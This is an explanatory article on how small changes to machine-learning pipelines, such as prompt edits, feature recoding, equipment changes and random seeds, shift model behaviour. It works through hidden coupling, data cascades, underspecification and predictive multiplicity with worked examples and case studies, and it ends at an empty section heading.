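# How small changes to machine-learning systems shift their behaviour, and who answers for the result

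## What counts as a small change, and what is hidden coupling?

A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, is a program that takes much of its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Each system depends on data, training runs, tests and supporting software, and engineers keep adjusting parts of these. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added two length limits to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code was to write at most 25 words between actions, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the limits four days after release.

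A pipeline is the whole chain from data collection through training and testing to live use. A behavioural shift is a change in what the system does for its users, and a regression is a shift for the worse after an update. Two parts of a pipeline have a hidden coupling when they depend on each other in a way that nobody documents or checks, so an engineer who changes one part affects the other without noticing. Systems with many such couplings tend to be brittle, meaning that a small edit can change their behaviour a great deal.

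### From data to a working system

The spam filter's pipeline starts with data, which are old messages that people have labelled as spam or not. Code turns each message into features, which are numbers such as the count of links or the age of the sender's account. Training then searches for good weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how much each feature counts. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, unless someone updates it. Testing measures how well the model classifies messages that were left out of training. In serving, the model scores live mail, and software moves anything above a chosen threshold to the junk folder.

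People make small changes at every stage. Someone corrects a logging bug, which slightly changes what a field means from then on. Someone else adds a feature, shortens the training run, replaces last year's test messages with newer ones, or adjusts the threshold slightly because a manager lost an invoice.

A language model has a longer pipeline. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token from those before it. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published how they trained it. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides the first part of training into three stages. The model learns to predict tokens in an enormous body of text (pretraining), then in a smaller, more selective one (midtraining), and then in long documents (long-context extension). Fine-tuning follows, which trains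 an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the examples are prompts paired with responses to imitate. In preference optimisation, they are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers, a procedure gives each a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo's developers used a variant in which a fixed rule, rather than a second trained model, scores the answer.

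After that the weights stay fixed, and developers shape behaviour from outside the model. They write a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) and build a harness (the software that manages the model's context, tools, memory and settings). Serving a language model also requires specialised chips, compilers and software that routes each request to a machine.

A small change might be a stricter filter on web pages in pretraining, a few hundred extra examples in fine-tuning, or a slight bonus for short answers in reinforcement learning. It might also be a sentence added to the system prompt, a harness update that drops some older messages from view, or a move to a newer chip. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) defines a prompt broadly. The definition includes the code that fetches and formats supporting text, the settings that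 govern how the model picks tokens, and even the choice of model, so a change to any of these counts as a change to the prompt.

Olmo's recipe also contains some couplings that later engineers could have missed if its developers hadn't written them down. The family has an Instruct variant, which follows instructions, and a Think variant, which reasons at length before it answers. Both go through the same "thinking" fine-tuning stage, because that stage improved Instruct's mathematics and code without lengthening its output, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Retuning the stage for Think would therefore change Instruct too. The developers also discarded reinforcement-learning prompts that the model already solved too often, so earlier training affects which prompts remain.

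### What "small" measures

An edit can be small in the number of lines it touches, the data it adds or the computing power it needs. People also call a change small because they expect it to have little effect. The first three are easy to count before release, but they do not measure how much behaviour shifts. A programmer can rewrite thousands of lines without altering anything a user sees, and two sentences in a prompt were enough to lower Claude Code's results. The expected effect does concern behaviour, but it is a guess, and people often use it to decide how much to test the change.

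*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gives a clear example of the mismatch. A company moves to a new product-numbering scheme and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old number for some older products. A year later, in what looks like a minor clean-up of an obsolete field, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers and so removes an input the model was using.

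Companies also have a financial reason to trust the guess when they edit a prompt. Dingler points out that a company can rerun its ordinary code tests for almost nothing, but pays for model calls every time it tests a prompt. The number of calls is the number of test inputs times the samples per input times the model calls in each chain. With 500 inputs, five samples per input and four calls per chain, checking a one-word edit takes 10,000 calls.

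### The Google account of hidden coupling

Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning creates a kind of technical debt that programmers can't find by reading the code, because it lies in the relations between the parts of the system. The table lists their main categories with an example of each, several from the spam filter.

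| Category | The dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Training fits all the weights to all the inputs at once | A new feature overlaps with the link count, and the weight on links falls |
| Correction cascade | A second model learns to correct the output of a first | A hospital adds its own correction to a general filter; an improved general filter then makes the hospital's results worse |
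| Undeclared consumer | Another system uses the model's output without the owners' knowledge | A fraud team reads spam scores out of a log file |
| Unstable data dependency | An input comes from a source that changes on its own schedule | The source repairs a miscalibrated signal, and a model that had adapted to the error goes wrong |
| Feedback loop | The model's output influences its later training data | Users can click only on what the system shows them |
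| Configuration debt | Correct behaviour rests on settings and exceptions that few people track | Engineers logged a feature wrongly from 14 to 17 September, and later training runs must allow for it |

Because of entanglement, changing one of a model's inputs rarely affects only that input's weight. Suppose a model has inputs x₁ to xₙ and the values of x₁ rise. When the model is retrained, the best weight for x₁ changes, and the best weights for the other n − 1 inputs may change too, because they were fitted together with x₁. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting or the selection of data. The paper's slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is stronger than its argument, which is that the other weights *may* change. That argument rests on engineers' long experience, with no measurement of how often this happens or how large the effect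 is.

Splitting work among several models and combining their answers does not always prevent hidden coupling. This approach often works well because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can make the combined answers less accurate if its remaining mistakes now coincide with those of the others.

In a feedback loop the coupling runs through the users, which makes it harder to see. Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a conference talk, offered a case small enough to work by hand. A website estimates the chance of a click as

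*P*(click) = *F*(position) × *G*(context, item)

where *F* is the effect of the position on the page and *G* the appeal of the item. In truth the position effect depends on the context: 0.8 for the top slot and 0.2 for the second in one context, 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The model has room for only one pair of values, so let it settle on 0.7 and 0.3. Each context has a better item, with a true appeal of 0.12, and a weaker one, with 0.10.

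Suppose the weaker item starts on top in the first context. Its click rate is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which the model divides by 0.7 to estimate an appeal of 0.114. The better item, in second place, has a click rate of 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, and the model estimates its appeal at 0.08. The weaker item therefore stays on top after retraining, and each new batch of clicks leads to the same mistake. In the second context, the model underestimates the appeal of whichever item is on top, so the two items swap places at every retraining if the model learns only from the latest clicks. All this happens without anyone editing the system. An engineer who then makes an edit will judge it on data that the feedback loop has already distorted.

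Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, apply these categories to agents, in which a language model plans steps and operates other software. Their counterpart of the correction cascade is the prompt cascade, in which a team adds "be polite", later "do not promise refunds", and later a demand for a certain data format, until the prompt is hard to edit safely. The unstable dependency is now a model rented from a vendor. When the vendor updates it, a prompt that worked last week may work differently, although the company using it has changed nothing. *PromptDebt* (2025), a study of shortcuts that developers had themselves flagged in the code of language-model projects, found that prompts were the most common subject among the problems specific to such models. Because the study covers only flagged shortcuts, it leaves out every coupling that the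 developers had not noticed.

### Why ordinary software can contain a change

In ordinary software, programmers limit how far a change spreads by dividing a program into modules that interact only through interfaces, which specify what each module accepts and returns. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows the value of this by comparing two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step has its own module and every module relies on how the text is stored in memory, so packing the characters differently means changing every module. In the second, only one module relies on the storage format and the others get characters through its interface, so the same change affects only that module.

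This works because an interface is a contract. A sorting routine is guaranteed to return sorted output for any list, and the programmer who calls it need not know how it works inside. Bottou compared it with an imaginary object recogniser sold with a guarantee of less than 1% errors across 1,000 kinds of object. That guarantee refers to one test set. Given pictures unlike those in the test set, the recogniser may output nonsense without breaching the guarantee, so Bottou called it a weak contract. A strong contract is hard to write because, as Sculley and colleagues also point out, people resort to machine learning where they cannot express the desired behaviour as rules.

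A contract can be statistical, for instance specifying that at least 95% of outputs on a reference set have the required format. Dingler recommends such contracts but concedes they are weaker than the usual kind. Two versions of a model can both meet that threshold and still fail on different cases.

Where contracts are weak, even careful teams can interfere with each other. In another of Bottou's examples, a red team chooses what a web page recommends and shows a small share of random items to discover good ones. A blue team chooses fonts, and its model learns which recommendations users dislike and prints those in smaller type. The red team sees that its random items attract few clicks, concludes that there is little left to discover and cuts back the exploration. When it tests an improvement to its model, the results get worse, and the team takes this as proof that it got the model right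 the first time. Bottou says that supervising teams closely enough to catch this does not scale much beyond two teams.

A fair reply is that ordinary software is full of hidden dependencies too. Google's engineers call this pattern Hyrum's Law. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its contract promised. Their example is the hash set, a collection that returns its items in no guaranteed order. Programs come to depend on the order anyway. Some languages shuffle it on purpose to prevent this, and some code uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, have the same problem. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes one symptom, compiler output that varies because a standard library update changed the order of items that count as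 equal. The damage can be severe, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved in a way nobody expected. Parnas himself admitted that his better design prescribed an order unnecessarily.

Hidden coupling is older than machine learning, but it is harder to find in a learned model, and it is harder to decide who was at fault. These are the main differences from ordinary software. When a program breaks because it relied on the order of a hash set, engineers can check the set's documented contract, see that it doesn't guarantee an order, and conclude that the caller was at fault. Compilers can also trace which code depends on which. Sculley and colleagues noted in 2015 that comparable tools for data were much rarer. A model's weights also come with no contract stating which behaviour users can rely on.

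### Cause, accountability and liability

When a change does harm, who caused it and who must answer for it are separate questions. Causal responsibility is a matter of fact about whose act or omission contributed to the result. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and bear consequences for it, and liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm. The Claude Code limits lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so no single line was the whole cause, and how to divide responsibility among several small contributions is contested. Anthropic nevertheless publicly explained that change and two other faults, and reset usage limits for all subscribers. When Air Canada's support chatbot invented a refund policy, a tribunal held the airline to it, in what Dingler describes as the first ruling of its kind.

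## What happens to a model when one of its inputs changes?

Entanglement is easiest to follow in a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a model estimates a quantity *z*, such as how ill a patient is, from two imperfect measurements of it. Across patients *z* averages zero and has a variance of 1, the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Each measurement equals *z* plus random noise that also has a variance of 1:

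*x*₁ = *z* + *e*₁  and  *x*₂ = *z* + *e*₂

The two noises have nothing to do with each other or with *z*. The model's estimate is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the weights that make the mean squared error as small as possible. Subtracting the estimate from *z* leaves (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)*z* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂. Because the three parts are independent, their squares simply add up on average:

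*E* = (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)² + *w*₁²*s*₁ + *w*₂²*s*₂

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the noise variances. The first term is the error from the part of *z* missing from the model's output, and the other two are the error from noise in the inputs. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives *w*₁*s*₁ = *w*₂*s*₂ = 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂. When both noise variances are 1, each weight is 1/3 and the error is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.333.

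### A change of units

Now someone changes the units of feature 2, so that every value doubles, and nobody retrains the model. The weight of 1/3 now multiplies 2*x*₂, which means that the original measurement counts for 2/3. The error becomes

*E* = (1 − 1/3 − 2/3)² + 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556

Doubling the feature destroyed no information, since halving the values would recover the originals. Retraining would also correct the problem by giving the doubled feature a weight of 1/6, which would bring the error back to 0.333. Until one of these is done, one noisy measurement has twice as much influence on the model's output as it should.

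Sculley and colleagues warned that a silent correction to a miscalibrated input can hurt the model that uses it, and the same algebra shows why. Suppose the doubling was a mistake and the model has since been retrained on the doubled values. When an engineer fixes the mistake, feature 2 counts for only 1/6, and the error rises from 0.333 to 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 0.389.

### An improvement that raises the stakes

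If the team that owns feature 1 in the original model buys a better instrument that cuts the feature's noise variance to 0.25, the error falls to 0.25 even without retraining. With retraining, the rule above makes *w*₁ four times *w*₂, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/6, and the error is 1/36 + 4/36 + 1/36 = 0.167, half the original error.

Some months later, feature 1 fails and the software substitutes zero for it. Only feature 2 still contributes, so the error is (1 − *w*₂)² + *w*₂². With the new weight of 1/6, the error is 25/36 + 1/36 = 0.722, compared with 0.556 if the weight had stayed at 1/3.

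| Situation | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Feature 2 doubles, no retraining | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.556 |
| Feature 1 improves, model retrained | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| Feature 1 fails before the improvement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.556 |
| Feature 1 fails after the improvement | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.722 |

A model trained on feature 2 alone would give it a weight of 1/2 and have an error of 0.5, so losing feature 1 makes that much error unavoidable. The rest comes from stale weights, which add 0.056 before the improvement and four times as much, 0.222, after it.

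The owners of feature 1 improved their measurement, and retraining shifted weight towards that feature, though nobody had decided that the model should rely more on it. The people in charge of feature 2 saw no change. An outage of feature 1 would now do more harm, but there is no record of this unless someone compares the weights before and after retraining. An improvement can therefore deepen a hidden coupling while every test score goes up.

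That is a poor argument against improving the model, because the improved model has the lower average error unless feature 1 is unavailable more than half the time. The improvement does concentrate the harm in the rare periods when the feature is missing, which is a reason to plan for them. The example understates the problem in practice, because least squares has one best answer, while the weights of larger models also vary with the random numbers used in training.

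### A hospital replaces its record system

The best-documented field case is from 2008, when Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for instance, went from item 211 to item 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) examines how this would have affected a model in use at the time. The study and its models are now dated, but few others isolate a recording change so well.

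Researchers usually can't run such a test, because the public copy of these records disguises the dates of treatment. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay. They took 21,877 first stays in intensive care and used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours, with a few demographic features, to predict whether the patient would die there. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

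Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the new system arrived, the old codes went blank, so all the models' clinical measurements failed at once, in the same way as feature 1. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later one, with the original codes and after a repair.

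| Model | Fall with original codes | Fall after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network built to handle gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The researchers fixed the problem by grouping equivalent measurements. They used clinical knowledge to sort the 181 codes by hand into 68 concepts, then converted the values in each group to the same unit and averaged them. For example, both heart-rate codes went into one group, and glucose from a finger prick was grouped with glucose from a laboratory sample. Grouping loses some detail, but it raised the random forest's average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85. Less laborious alternatives did not work as well. Software that grouped codes by the wording of their descriptions partly restored performance in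 some models and not at all in others, and a purely statistical compression did worse than leaving the codes alone.

Yearly retraining did not solve the problem quickly either, since the falls in the table happened in models that were retrained every year. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of data from the new system. Recovery was probably slow because most of the training records still used the old codes.

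The usual way of testing, which shuffles all the years together before splitting them into training and test data, would have hidden much of this. Tested that way, the random forest scored 0.82 on the original codes, against 0.76 when it had to predict forward in time. Shuffling puts the new codes in the training data, where they could not have been for any model in use before 2008. The falls in the table may partly reflect other changes between 2003 and 2012. But the repaired models were tested on the same patients and years, so the difference between the two columns is good evidence that the change in coding caused most of the falls.

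### Data cascades

The closest thing to a survey of how common such problems are outside one hospital is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). It draws on interviews with 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, loan decisions and landslide detection, in India, the United States and parts of East and West Africa. It introduced the term *data cascade* for a chain of compounding events that begins with a problem in the data and does harm further down the pipeline. Of the practitioners interviewed, 92% described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a given project.

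Those percentages come from people's own accounts, and the researchers found many of their interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts. The interviews show that practitioners in these fields readily recognise the problem, but not what share of all projects has it.

The researchers traced the cascades to four causes, which often overlapped. The most common, found among 54.7% of interviewees, was exposure to changing physical conditions. A traffic-violation model could fail completely because weather had moved a roadside camera. Eye-disease models trained on spotless images missed the disease when dust specks appeared on the image. The next most common causes were a lack of expertise in the subject (43.4%) and conflicting incentives (32.1%), as when field workers got no extra pay for careful recording. In one wildlife project, people forgot to reset a GPS app, which then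 logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless to the model.

Poor documentation between organisations was the least frequent cause, reported by 20.8% of interviewees. A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed the data's structure without understanding what it was for. Everyone involved could see the data, but nobody had written down who depended on its format.

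Cascades that began in the physical world took the longest to surface, sometimes two or three years, and nearly always surfaced in live use. Sambasivan and colleagues blame this partly on the measures that teams watched. Accuracy and similar scores describe the whole system, so they fall late and do not show which input went wrong.

### Credit scores, scanners and a model that coped

More recent cases involve systems in service or on live trial. The case affecting the most people concerns Equifax, one of the main US credit bureaus. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Equifax had sold wrong credit scores after putting "test code" on a live scoring server, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, dates the faulty code to March 2022. National Mortgage News' *CFPB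 orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reports the CFPB's finding that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have been offered worse credit as a result.

The code had not made any of those people borrow more or miss a payment. Equifax settled under the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) without admitting or denying the findings, and the $15 million penalty also covered failures in how it handled consumers' disputes. According to the order, lenders received wrong credit attributes, which are summary facts drawn from a person's file, as well as wrong scores. A lender that feeds these attributes into its own model has a feature 1 that belongs to another company, and may learn of a change only when its loans start to look unusual.

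The effects of changing equipment are harder to interpret. Google has built a system that scores mammograms and recommends recalling a woman for further tests when the score passes a threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran it on the images of 115,973 women screened in Britain in 2015 and 2016. The system recommended recalling 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer one. The comparison was not randomised, so the women and the clinics may also differ, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) also reports variation across several vendors, and notes that most earlier studies had tested an algorithm at one site on a single device.

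The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. They had set the threshold using images from 2016, and the live images came from 2023. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team reset the threshold, the system's recalls fell to 6.7% and 10%, which was still about twice the human reader's rate at the second service.

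The system ranked images equally well in both periods, with an area under the curve (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.98. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score drifts upwards and the threshold stays fixed, the measure doesn't change but more women's scores cross the threshold. A team that monitored only the ranking would have missed that recalls had gone far above target.

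Some models perform about as well despite such changes. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a model used in a live record system at Stanford to predict whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a harmful mutation. During the trial, an update to the record software changed the names of medications, and the laboratory expanded the test to cover more genes, which changed what the model was predicting. The model's AUROC was 0.76 on past records and 0.77 in live use.

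The model relied most on age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts, so the renamed medications may have had little influence on its predictions. Similarly, doubling a feature in the two-feature example does almost nothing if its weight is near zero. However, the live trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.87 is wide enough that there could have been a sizeable loss of accuracy. The result gives some reason to doubt that every change does damage, but it is weak evidence that this one did none.

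### Pipeline changes and world changes

The Boston codes and the Equifax error were changes in the pipeline, where the record changed although the facts behind it had not. In a change in the world, people or events themselves change and the pipeline records the change accurately. Restoring or translating the input usually fixes a pipeline change. When the world has changed, the input is still correct, so the model needs retraining or a new threshold.

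Engineers often can't tell from monitoring data whether an input's units have changed or the patients have. They commonly watch the distribution of each input because the true outcomes arrive late. Kelly and colleagues, for example, needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that readers had missed. In the two-feature example, feature 2 starts with a variance of 2. If a change of units doubles its values, the variance rises to 8. It also rises to 8 if the units stay the same but the patients become more varied, so that *z* has a variance of 7. If everything follows a bell curve, the two changes produce exactly the same chart for feature 2.

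Suppose the patients have changed, but an engineer thinks the chart shows a units error and halves feature 2. This raises the model's error from 1.0 to 1.89. The opposite mistake is to retrain the model on a broken input. That works for a while, but the new weights depend on the fault, so fixing it later will make the predictions worse, as with the corrected units above.

Feature 1 would show which change had happened here, because a change in the patients would affect both measurements and a change of units only one. In practice this check is less reliable, because real events can change some inputs and not others. The US Veterans Health Administration has a model that scores more than 5 million veterans each year on their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*,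 recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2020 and looked at the top tenth, whom the service treats as high-risk. Of the veterans in that group, 18.3% went on to be admitted or die based on the 2016 scores, compared with 14.3% based on the 2020 scores. The researchers estimated that this drop meant about 18,000 extra false alarms.

The model's performance barely changed until 2018, and most of the shift in its inputs came with the Covid-19 pandemic. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, including clinic visits, telehealth, hospital stays and some laboratory results, while diagnoses and prescriptions changed little. Someone who saw only the charts could reasonably have suspected that the software that logs visits had caused the shift.

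The shifted inputs may not have been the main cause. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without them, its performance deteriorated no less. The deterioration seems instead to come from bad outcomes becoming rarer, falling from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%. The model always flags a tenth of veterans, and it caught about 48% of bad outcomes at both ends of the period. Dividing 48% of 2.97% by a tenth gives about 14% of flagged veterans with a bad outcome, almost exactly the share observed. The fall in bad outcomes doesn't necessarily mean that veterans became healthier. The researchers note that recorded outcomes can also change because people stay away from hospital, data quality improves, or doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria.

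The London mammograms probably mix both kinds of change. The two sets of images were taken seven years apart, and the human readers' results shifted as well as the system's, which suggests that the machines were not the only cause. Cancers are also rare (73 among 9,266 women), with around ten in a typical week, and Kelly and colleagues found large weekly swings in both human and AI results. Such swings could mask a slow drift for some time.

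Missing data are especially ambiguous. One person interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues recalled a system that tracked older adults' medication and stopped receiving data from one user. The user had died, but a flat battery or a software fault would have left the same gap. The interviewee worried that in mental health, a gap in the data may itself be a sign that somebody is getting worse. A pipeline that fills gaps with an average value removes that sign.

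Researchers can occasionally distinguish the effects of incomplete live data from those of a change over time by comparing what the model received live with what the archive held later. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (2026), which covers planned surgery at a British hospital trust, describes two models whose performance held steady over eight months of past records. When the researchers tested them on live data, the model that used notes from patients' pre-operative assessments lost more accuracy. Many of the notes in the archive had been missing from the live feed when the model needed them, apparently because they became available only afterwards. The researchers concluded that incomplete live data, rather than a change over time, was the likely cause. If they had attributed the drop to a change in the patients and retrained on a newer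 archive, they would probably have trained the model on late entries again.

The evidence that settles such questions is often a dated note of what someone did, kept outside the data. One aquaculture team in the study by Sambasivan and colleagues kept detailed field notes while collecting data in Nordic waters that it had little chance of visiting again. When part of the dataset later looked wrong, the team used a note of the time of a lunch break to explain the problem and save a large part of the data.

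## How differently can models behave that pass the same tests?

A neural network has so many weights that many different settings fit the data about equally well, whereas the two-feature model has one best pair of weights. The settings that training reaches depend partly on the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. An engineer can therefore rerun the same code on the same data with a new seed and get a model that scores the same but treats some people differently.

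A pipeline is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on test examples held back at random from the same source as the training data. The engineer then can't tell from the tests which behaviour the model has. The broadest study of this is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a team mostly from Google.

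### Two forecasts from one set of cases

They began with a standard epidemic model, which is small enough to work through. Each infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, infections therefore grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*. We can estimate this difference from the first weeks of case counts, but not β and *D* separately.

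If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, a disease with β = 1.2 and *D* = 1 fits, and so does one with β = 0.25 and *D* = 20. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*))/(β*D*), or 1.5% for the first disease and 48% for the second. Testing the two forecasts on more early cases would not distinguish them. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists resolve this with outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

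### The same pipeline, trained again

The researchers then trained large neural networks several times for each task, using the same pipeline and usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. They next ran stress tests, which use altered or specially chosen inputs to check for behaviour that matters in use.

If all the retrained models fail a stress test in the same way, the cause is probably the data or the design. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, because ink predicted cancer in the training images. With underspecification, some of the models instead do well on the stress test and others do badly.

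| Task and model | Models trained | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photos (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photos: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Naming objects in photos (BiT, larger and trained on more images) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photos with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
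| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

These models date from 2020 or earlier and their scores are outdated, but the contrast between the last two columns is still useful. The ResNet-50 models' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. An engineer could not have used the scores on ordinary photos to pick the models that did better on altered ones, because the two sets of scores had little or no correlation.

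BERT was a language model with 340 million weights. The researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Their stress test for sentence similarity measured, in effect, whether the model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". Some models' ratings followed the real gender balance of occupations closely and others' only loosely, and how closely they followed it was almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. On the pronoun task, changing the random seed produced a slightly wider range of results than earlier researchers had found between different types of model. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, so a company that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it inherits the effects of a random choice someone else made.

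The medical results support the same conclusion but are less certain. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from their training data, and the difference was larger than the small number of such photographs would explain (*p* = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions varied more than expected on one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03). Four tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues called the skin result exploratory.

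One study trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure of how well alerts matched real cases. The study then stress-tested the versions by moving each patient's record to a different time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed many of their alerts, and the changes in one version mostly involved different patients and times from those in the other. One version therefore relied much more than the other on when staff order tests, which can differ between hospitals and change over time.

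BiT shows that scale alone did not solve the problem in 2020. But current language models are far larger than BERT, so BERT's numbers may not hold for them. Repeating the experiment on a current model would mean paying to pretrain it several times, so direct evidence is hard to get.

### How many people can two models disagree about?

Equal test scores limit how often two models can disagree. Suppose a lender tests two credit models on 1,000 past applicants, and each model is wrong about 100 of them. Each model has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong about an applicant, they have given the same answer. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen for at most 200 applicants.

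If both misjudge the same *k* people, each is alone in its error on another 100 − *k*, and the number of disagreements is

2 × (100 − *k*) = 200 − 2*k*

Both models are 90% accurate on the test whatever the value of *k*. The value of *k* can range from 100, when the models make identical errors and never disagree, to 0, when they share no errors and disagree on 200 people. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about roughly 10 people and disagree on roughly 180. Models trained on the same data usually share more errors than that, because some applicants are hard for any model to classify correctly.

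Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned this into a general measure. Take the best available model, with error rate *R*, and collect every model of the same type whose error rate is at most *R* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. They allow the tolerance because a model that is slightly worse on past data may turn out better in use. The problem has predictive multiplicity if any of these competing models gives somebody a different prediction from the best one. They measure how much in two ways:

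- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the best model with a single competitor.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor.

By the same reasoning as in the credit example, discrepancy can't exceed *R* + (*R* + ε), or 2*R* + ε. This limit doesn't apply to ambiguity. If ten credit models are each wrong about a different 100 of the 1,000 applicants, switching between any two changes 200 decisions, so discrepancy is 20%. But for every applicant, one model is wrong and the other nine are right, so ambiguity is 100%.

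Marx and colleagues measured both on eight sets of US criminal-justice data. One was the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica gathered to investigate a commercial risk score. The researchers trained their own simple linear models on it to predict rearrest, and the best was wrong about 32.7% of people. When they allowed one percentage point more error, they found a competitor that changed 17% of the predictions, and ambiguity was 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

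They found these competitors by an exhaustive mathematical search. When they instead fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data with standard software, ambiguity appeared to be only 10% and discrepancy 7%. Retraining a model a few dozen times will probably miss much of the possible disagreement too. But the search also finds models that developers might never have trained. Ambiguity therefore measures how many people's outcomes a developer could have changed by choosing a different model, not the chance that a new seed would change them.

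Ambiguity affects some groups more than others. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports a different pattern for the risk of rearrest, with 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. The same study found that the results depend heavily on which performance measure defines the competing models, so an ambiguity figure means little unless that measure is stated.

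### What an update hides

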